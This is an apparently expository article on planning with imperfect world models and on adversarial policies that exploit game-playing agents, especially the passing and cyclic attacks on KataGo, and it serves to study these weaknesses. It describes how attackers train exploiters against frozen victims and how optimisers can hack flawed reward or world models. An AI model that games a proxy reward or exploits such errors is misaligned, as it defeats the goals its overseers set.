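The value of B comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At each step, the model and the world agree about at least a share 1 − δ of the probability they had agreed about so far. After t steps they still agree about at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. In the worst case the agent earns 1 per step in one of them and, wherever they have diverged, nothing in the other. Adding up the discounted difference, with h for the effective horizon, gives

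B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Setting B equal to ε and rearranging gives the equation for H.

No formula using δ alone can improve on this limit, because some tasks reach it. In one such task, the starting state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a dead state gives no reward and has no exit. One action is always safe and the other leads to the dead state with probability δ, but the model swaps the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 11/1.1 = 10. The model swaps these values, so the inversion is exactly 1.

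| Worst model error δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε is 10% of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With ε fixed at 1, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 lengthens the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101, so a model a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. But a fixed ε becomes stricter as the horizon grows. An inversion of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at 11 steps and only 1% at 101. If ε is instead a fixed share f of H, the equation becomes

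H = 1 + f/((1 − f)δ)

and the horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy, as in the last column.

These requirements are hard to meet with a learned model. With an effective horizon of 100, ruling out inversions above 10% of the largest possible return requires a δ of about 0.0011 or less. The worst-predicted transition in the task sets δ, so every transition must meet this bound. Estimating a single fifty-fifty transition with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 observations of it.

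### The simulation lemma

The safe horizon builds on the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its real value. For an agent that knows the rewards exactly, the classic bound is h(h − 1)δ. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this roughly quadratic growth in h as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps ahead.

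Lobel and Parr point out that the classic bound adds an error of δ at every step, even after the model's predicted distribution of states has stopped overlapping with the real one. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02, it allows a value error of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Their bound gives 66. When δ is 0.0001, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.98.

The simulation lemma also limits what an agent loses by planning. The policy that is best in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by at most 2B, since the model can overvalue the first by B and undervalue the second by B. Within the safe horizon B is at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. For an agent that simply takes the highest-scoring policy, this guarantee is more useful than ε-unexploitability, which doesn't by itself limit the loss. A pair of policies counts as an inversion only if the true gap and the gap in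 the model both exceed ε. Suppose ε is 1, and one policy is really better by 5 but the model scores the other 0.1 higher. This pair doesn't count as an inversion, yet the agent could lose 5.

Experiments support the advice to plan less far ahead when the model is less accurate. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated this on randomly generated tasks. Intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data used to estimate the model.

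The safe-horizon theorem compares the model and the world under the same discount factor. If an agent cares about the next 100 steps but plans with an effective horizon of 10, the guarantee covers only 10-step value.

### From a possible inversion to a real loss

The bound on inversions can be far above the largest inversion in a given task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated the actual inversions for two exploitable pairs of models in their three-state example, with an effective horizon of 10. One pair had a δ of 0.81 and a largest inversion of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The other had a δ of 0.64 and a largest inversion of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. In this comparison, a smaller δ didn't mean a smaller inversion.

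One reason is that δ counts errors that don't matter for the task. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for this task, and the other six record things like a colour and the position of a drifting object. The same planner succeeded 97% of the time with a model that had errors only in the irrelevant numbers, and 37% with a model whose errors were mostly in the relevant ones, although the two models' total errors differed by just 1%.

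A model that always predicts the wrong colour has a δ of 1, the maximum, because it never predicts the right next state. It is also exploitable in the strict sense, since the set of all policies includes some that act sensibly only when they see red, and the model gives the wrong value for these. Its errors would not affect a planner that ignores colour, but they began to matter when Wang, Fan and Huang changed the task so that colour determined which of two goals was safe.

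Errors that several options share also cancel when an agent compares them, so a flawed model can still rank the options correctly. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested how well this works for whole policies in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. They trained 45 policies for a simulated running task and 45 for a walking task, then ranked each group with a learned model. The rank correlations imply that the model misordered about 2% of the 990 pairs of running policies and 10% of the pairs of walking policies.

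Robotics researchers have found similar results when comparing small numbers of policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video model to predict how well eight policies would perform on real two-armed robots. The model ranked them accurately but underestimated every success rate. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one world model ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator. Another misordered several and underrated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points, which is a serious flaw in a tool for picking the best policy. *AnyRank* (2026) reports that video world models predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are numerous and diverse.

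These tests use already trained policies, but optimising a policy against the model tests the model more severely. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained each for another 500 steps inside the fixed model. Predicted and real returns then moved in opposite directions for three of the ten running policies and two of the ten walking policies. One policy's real return fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted return barely moved, from 372 to 373. On average the predicted returns fell too, but they missed most of the drop in real returns. So in most cases, unlike in Doom, the optimiser did not drive predicted returns up to inflated levels.

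The inevitability theorem can't predict outcomes like these, because it only proves that an inverted pair exists. The pair might consist of two policies that no planner would consider, or differ by a millionth of a point. Skalse and colleagues qualify their own result in the same way, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually harmless, since an optimiser is unlikely to find it.

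Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to actual harm. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and count reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. Applied to world models, this definition would count a case only when planning left the agent with less true reward than the base policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest this work as one way to refine their own definition.

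Competence at long tasks requires a fairly accurate model but leaves room for blind spots. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can achieve any goal made up of at most n sequential steps, with a success rate close to the best possible. It proves that anyone could extract a model of the environment from such an agent's choices, and it bounds that model's error. For an agent that handles 101 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent, the extracted probability of a fifty-fifty event is off by at most about 0.075. An error that large gives a safe horizon of less than 5 steps at ε = 1. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is.

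Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results all assume finitely many states and actions, leaving continuous and partly hidden environments, which include most of robotics, to future work. They also assume that the real transition model stays fixed. This holds if other agents follow fixed policies, because their behaviour is then part of the environment, but it fails once an agent adapts. For example, a buying agent that expects 1% of items to have the feature F may predict its usual sellers perfectly. If a seller who has noticed F starts bringing only items that have it, the buyer's prediction error jumps from 0 to 0.99, and a safe horizon calculated for the old sellers no longer applies.

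## How can a weak player be trained to beat a stronger one?

A seller who has noticed F needs only to know which items one particular buyer misprices, not to be a good trader. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found the same in contests between simulated robots, where robots that never stood up beat capable opponents.

### Opponents that hardly play

The experiments used four two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend simulates a football penalty. The other two games are versions of sumo, one with humanoids and one with four-legged "ants", in which a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen. Another team had trained the victim policies by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

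Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. They could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. Freezing the victim makes the game an ordinary single-agent task that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, a player who falls over loses, so the humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

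To check that the runner's observations were causing its falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in them with a fixed value. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker it lost 78% of games instead of 47%, so seeing the opponent is normally useful. An ideal Bayesian agent facing a fixed opponent would never expect to do worse by seeing more, because it could ignore what it saw.

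Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, though they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. The adversaries did poorly in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant has fewer joint positions it can use to confuse its victim (15 numbers instead of 24), but four legs may also make the victim harder to topple.

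Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

The humanoids reacted to what they observed without planning ahead. A planner might avoid such traps by checking where each move leads. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which does plan ahead and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them.

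KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, which is a first guess at how good the move is. The *value head* estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone, playing the policy head's suggestions, is about as strong as a weak professional.

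*Monte Carlo tree search* improves on these first guesses by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The value head scores that position, and the search updates the averages along the path. At KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest

V + α × P × √N / (1 + n)

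V is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant α controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule from the opponent's side. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo favours the move with the most visits.

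In this formula, the probability the policy head gives a move strongly affects how soon the search tries it. Suppose α is 1 and there are only two moves, one with an average value of 0.60 and an untried one with a provisional value of 0.55. If the policy head gives the untried move a probability of 0.1, the search tries it after 10 visits. If the probability is 0.001, the search tries it only after about 4,300 visits, even if the move wins the game.

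KataGo trains by playing against itself. It adjusts its policy head to match the moves that the search preferred, and its value head to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then provides better examples for the network.

KataGo is therefore a model-based optimiser, but an unusual one, because its model of the rules is exact. A simulated move leads to the same position as the real move. The errors are in its learned estimates. The search can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so it uses the value head to evaluate the positions where it stops and the policy head to guide which moves it explores. If the value head overrates a position, the search favours lines that lead there, just as the buying agent favoured items with F.

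Self-play should expose some of these errors, since each copy of the program benefits from the other's mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0. Real training runs lack this guarantee. Both sides use the same network, so if neither copy steers towards a certain kind of position, the network gets little training in evaluating it.

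### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but they didn't use its weights. They call this *grey-box* access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. They also tracked how much computing power they used, since with enough of it an "attack" could simply mean training a better Go program.

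The method, *victim-play*, replaces self-play with games between the adversary and a frozen victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the victim. Its network is small, using about 2% as much computation per position as the largest victim's, and starts with random weights. Starting from random weights encourages the adversary to look for unusual strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger KataGo.

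The adversary's search also has to predict the victim's replies. Ordinary self-play search predicts the opponent's moves with the player's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the player. *Adversarial MCTS* uses the adversary's network on the adversary's turns, but samples a move from the victim's policy head on the victim's turns. The adversary can then plan around the mistakes this victim is likely to make.

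An adversary that starts with random weights would lose nearly every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained it on secondary predictions, such as who will own each point on the board, which it can learn from lost games, and they matched it against progressively stronger victims. In the longer of two training runs, it began against an early KataGo network without search and moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. Once it reached the strongest network, its opponent's search increased in stages from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and it had to win 75% of games to advance.

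One of the two runs produced an adversary that makes KataGo pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took about 20 days on a single V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The other run produced a "cyclic" adversary, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, far more than it takes to beat the best humans. Although this adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, its training took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's computing, because each game included the victim's deep searches.

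### How well must the adversary predict its victim?

Drawing the victim's replies from its policy head leaves out the victim's search, so the adversary plans against a weaker player than the one it faces. Wang and colleagues also tried a *recursive* variant that runs the victim's search whenever the victim is to move. This predicts the victim's moves as well as possible, apart from the randomness in its search, but multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits in the victim's search.

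Simulating the victim's search can make a large difference. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the passing adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search and 15% when it didn't. Giving the version without the simulation more visits of its own didn't help. But when KataGo had 16 visits, even the version that simulated its search won only 8% of games. Accurate prediction was no longer enough, because KataGo's search had begun to detect the trick.

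Simulating the victim's search did not improve the final cyclic adversary's results in tests of up to 128 victim visits, because the method that used less compute already worked so well. Simulation may still help against deeper searches. The cyclic adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, and a Go expert on the team found that it had given up a winning position in five of those losses. Simulating KataGo with 10 visits found a winning move in two of the five positions, 100 visits found one in a third position, and 100,000 visits found one in all five. Wang and colleagues also suggest training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves that the victim makes after searching. This would take less compute than simulating the search, but it would require access to the victim's weights.

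### Beating the champion and losing to novices

The evidence that the adversary exploits a weakness in KataGo comes from its games against other opponents. Its high win rate against KataGo isn't enough, because a better Go player would also win. That win rate, 97%, corresponds to a gap of about 600 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning. If a single rating captured skill at Go, the adversary would rank far above KataGo, and humans would have almost no chance of beating it.

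A Go novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rating was around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle is an example of *non-transitivity*, and it means the adversary can't be winning simply because it is better at Go.

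When the adversary played humans, it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary often fails even against other versions of KataGo. A generally strong player also wouldn't need better predictions, since KataGo uses its own network to predict its opponents' moves during search and still beats humans.

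Earlier work had argued that non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, fades in games like Go as players become more skilled. The humanoids had already shown a similar pattern in contests that seem to have a clear order of ability. The masked runner nearly always beat the adversary that defeated the ordinary runner, although the ordinary runner did better against a normal blocker.

A cycle is a useful test because it distinguishes a specific weakness in the victim from a general lack of skill. Exploitation can also occur without a cycle, since a strong all-round player can exploit a weak one.

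### Other ways to look for weaknesses

Poker researchers measured worst-case performance in large games before the Go attacks. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied a two-player form of poker with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Their method, *local best response*, tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 pairs of cards that the bot being tested might hold. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the bot's actions, using the bot's own strategy. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected value, assuming that if the bot doesn't fold immediately, neither player will raise again.

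The four competition bots tested each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to this opponent. (The big blind is a forced bet used as a unit of stakes.) Folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. In the 2016 competition, by contrast, the average differences between the top three bots were less than 0.02 big blinds per hand. The least exploitable bot tested had also lost its match against one of the others, so results between strong players were weak evidence of how much each could lose in the worst case.

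A failed attack is weak evidence that a bot is safe. An attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and that bound can be uninformative if the attacker searches badly. In another of their tests, the local best response had a limited choice of bet sizes and lost about 0.54 big blinds per hand to a bot, though a true best response under the same limits would have won 0.09. With 56 bet sizes, the local best response won 2.4 per hand from the same bot.

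The poker method relies on rules of thumb specific to the game, so it can't be applied directly to Go. Timbers and colleagues' method, *approximate best response*, is more general. Like victim-play, it predicts the opponent's moves with the opponent's own policy during search, and increases the opponent's search during training. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero that used no search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Nobody had tested that replica against humans, but comparisons through other programs put its strength at 800 visits somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best.

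Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered positions instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones that, according to a strong program, did not affect the outcome, and looked for cases in which the target then chose a clearly losing move. With two added stones, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search and, against KataGo with 50 visits, in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero games. In one case KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a large white group. The policy head gave the capture such a low probability that the search still undervalued it after 50 visits.

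KataGo misjudges such positions even though they are close to ordinary play, but an opponent may be unable to create them in a game. Wang and colleagues object that the altered game record implies KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

More recent work on large games, such as *NashPG* (2025), still mostly trains a new opponent against a frozen policy. Some studies train several opponents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate exploiter for each seat in the bluffing game Liar's Poker, because the order of play may affect how much an exploiter can win. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods and reports the best result, which reduces the risk that a policy looks safe only because one exploiter learned poorly.

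Perfect play is also a poor way to find a learner's mistakes. In a theoretically lost position, a perfect player normally just delays defeat, without trying to confuse its opponent. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) therefore builds a Connect Four opponent that tries to force the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once the learner makes a mistake, the opponent plays the winning moves found by an exact solver.

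Training against a variety of opponents seems to help but hasn't eliminated the problem. In a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with a population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than a policy pretrained in the single-player version of the game, but a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them in more than half of its games.

### When the other player should be a partner

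These methods have a problem in cooperative games, where both players share a reward. The adversary can minimise the victim's reward most easily by refusing to cooperate, which shows nothing about the victim. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by two existing methods to do badly with certain partners stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) excludes such sabotage by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one possible partner. During training, the adversary learns only to score as highly as possible with a helper called a *manipulator*, which adjusts its own play so that the habits the adversary picks up will fail with the victim. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, because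 the policy that hurts the victim most is already the best response to the victim.

An agent playing the game Overcooked scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to move clockwise around its partner in a cramped kitchen, while the adversary moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Neither direction is better, so a sensible partner might choose either one, but the agent relied on its partner moving clockwise too.

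How badly a victim performs also depends on what the attacker optimises. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 with its training partner and 0.96 with a rational adversary that tried to minimise the agent's score. The agent's score fell to 0.16 when Lauffer and colleagues optimised the adversary to maximise the agent's *regret*, which here means how much worse it does than another agent paired with the same adversary.

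Regret can also identify situations that a better player would have handled. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program that plays a football video game. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position. It repeatedly alters known situations and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. This produces a map of many different failures across the pitch, including some involving offside, whereas training a single adversary may find only one failure.

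## What does KataGo misjudge, and how is it led there?

Wang and colleagues' two adversaries both win by steering KataGo into positions where it badly misjudges who is winning. In the passing attack, KataGo ends the game before its territory counts. In the cyclic attack, it neglects a large group of stones that it could easily have saved.

### The rules behind the attacks

Stones go on the intersections of the grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

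A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it even with best play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called *eyes*. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and dies at once. A group still on the board is *dead* if its owner can't save it.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the points. If they disagree, they can play on to settle it. Programs need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a player one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for nobody. These rules remove dead stones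 only from territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed on every turn. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

### Passing too early

The passing adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

Suppose the adversary plays Black and has a corner worth 60 points, plus 5 stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo has 50 stones on the board and surrounds the other 246 points, which form a single empty region. Human players would remove the stray stones and give KataGo 301 points to 60. Under the computer rules, the empty region touches stones of both colours, so neither player scores it. KataGo gets 50 points for its stones and 6.5 for playing White, and loses by 56.5 to 65.

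This trick gave the adversary its 99.9% win rate against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last stone, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the same results almost perfectly, so predicting them isn't too hard for a neural network.

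Exploiting this weakness takes almost no skill. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random, but won every game against it once the network could no longer pass early.

Some Go players didn't consider this a real defeat. A commenter on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack, objected that KataGo would have won under the rules humans use, and that the adversary was abusing a technicality of computer scoring. The commenter later added that the case was less clear-cut than it first seemed. Tony Wang, the first author, agreed that it was a technicality but replied that KataGo's training had covered it.

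The details of that training support him. KataGo trains under many combinations of rules, and its network receives the current combination as an input. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that the rules in these matches made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting close variants that differ only in details such as self-capture. No other combination was more common. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass the way humans do. KataGo therefore misjudged the game it was playing, although the critics are right that its position on the board was excellent.

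A short search is enough to show that passing loses, and the adversary could no longer win once KataGo examined 32 or more positions per move.

Wang and colleagues stopped the attack by allowing KataGo to pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own unconditionally safe territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

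But the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a *seki*, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. If nothing else on the board is worth playing, the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to, so it plays in the standoff and loses its stones. Another adversary, trained from a copy of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched version consistently but lost to the original.

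### A cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, so that it would have to find an exploit other than the passing trick. It learned to capture rings of stones. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game annotated by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the final adversary plays White.

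The adversary, playing White, opens so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts a small, square group in one quarter of the board that a good player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it treats White's moves there as safe to ignore.

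At move 74, White begins to use the stones that looked dead. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left. Meanwhile, KataGo links these stones into a loop around White's small group, as a wall of white stones grows outside the loop.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. The game lasted 298 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

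The final cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched network without search, and all 1,000 against the original. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo rather than the final 14%, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at the same number of visits.

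For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then it is usually too late to save the ring. In 25 games Pelrine examined, KataGo's last chance to win came on average about six moves before the capture.

In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. The table follows one game in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move.

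| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. In such games, its own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

The adversary follows the same plan in the games it loses. Pelrine studied ten of these, and in every one the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway, so those moves are weak evidence that KataGo had noticed the danger.

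The adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 × 12, although it also trained on smaller ones.

About 40% of the way through training, before it used rings, the adversary could beat a KataGo that played without search. It lured KataGo into building one large group with few liberties, usually not a ring, and left many single stones around it that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often lost everything by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect its stones. This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because the group could be saved until the last move and a search could find the capture in advance. The adversary switched to rings soon afterwards, and late in training it learned to set up rings that KataGo could no longer save several moves before the capture.

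One of KataGo's early, much weaker networks resisted these later attacks better than the strong ones. Pelrine's explanation is that it played many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The stronger networks played where they predicted they would gain more points.

### Why a ring looks safe

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's *convolutional* network, in which each layer updates every point using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to travel one step per layer. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

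A natural way to judge a group under this restriction is to pass a running total of liberties from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is 3 and the current stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed west is 4. This works when the group is a line or a branching shape, because the count stops at the end of each branch. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going round and includes the same liberties again.

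Suppose a ring of 20 stones has only 3 liberties left, each touching one stone. After 40 steps, messages have gone round the ring twice in each direction, collecting 6 liberties each way. The total at a stone with no liberty of its own would be 12 instead of 3. A group with 12 liberties normally doesn't need urgent defence.

Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to record which ones it has already visited. The code works if the connections only branch, but fails if they form a loop. Remembering where each liberty came from would fix the count, but it takes more of the neural network's capacity and is harder to learn.

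The misjudgment can't come only from miscounting liberties, because hand-written code supplies liberty counts as part of the input to KataGo's network. The network gets these counts because earlier Go programs sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups. But the current number of liberties doesn't determine whether a group will live. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes the faulty rule more broadly, as walking along the group in every direction and adding up eyes, liberties or both.

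*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether Wu's theory fully explains the error, since KataGo handles simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that his theory predicts this difference, because those groups aren't large rings. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the error went away, even if the group inside was still surrounded. The error also didn't depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops occur in nearly every game.

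In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know this without having reverse-engineered the network. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" Much of his evidence comes from the part of the network that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. By editing a position, he can see how the prediction for each group changes. He had also trained shallower networks years earlier and could see how far information about an eye spread along a group. Those networks no longer rated stones beyond that distance as definitely alive, although they belonged to the same group. Wu put his confidence that the explanation is broadly right at over 70%.

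To find signs of the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring. The change made practically no difference to the score, the best moves or which groups were alive, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The network's internal values, or *activations*, were similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. These channels didn't stand out in a control pair whose ring was already broken. They also changed markedly when KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions.

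So the network does process rings differently, and these channels are involved. But they may only reflect an error that arises earlier, because the networks with and without the extra training begin to differ around layer 21. Nobody has traced the repeated counting itself.

If step-by-step processing is part of the cause, a network that can relate distant points directly should do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing some convolutional layers with *transformer* blocks, in which every point can draw on every other point. The mixed network and a purely convolutional one both learned from a million games between strong human players. The mixed network's error in recognising rings was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. Over 24 games from the cyclic adversary, the probability of a successful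 attack was 24% against the mixed network and 70% against the convolutional one.

This supports Wu's account, but 24% is still a serious weakness, and the adversary in these games was trained against KataGo, not the new network. *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang and colleagues' project site, also reports that a Go program built on transformers was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

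### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Wu also argues that KataGo's training did little to correct the faulty rule. He estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even when such a ring does occur, it often lives for other reasons, so the faulty rule still gives the right answer.

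KataGo had played about 57 million training games by the time of the attack, so by Wu's estimate fewer than 57,000 of them contained such a ring. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, and correcting a rule that already works in 99.9% of games would barely reduce that average.

In theory, self-play should correct this. In *fictitious play*, an idealised version that provably converges to an equilibrium, each player repeatedly adopts the best response to the opponent's average play so far. If KataGo had learned this way, one copy would have discovered that it could win by attacking rings, and the other would have had to learn to defend them.

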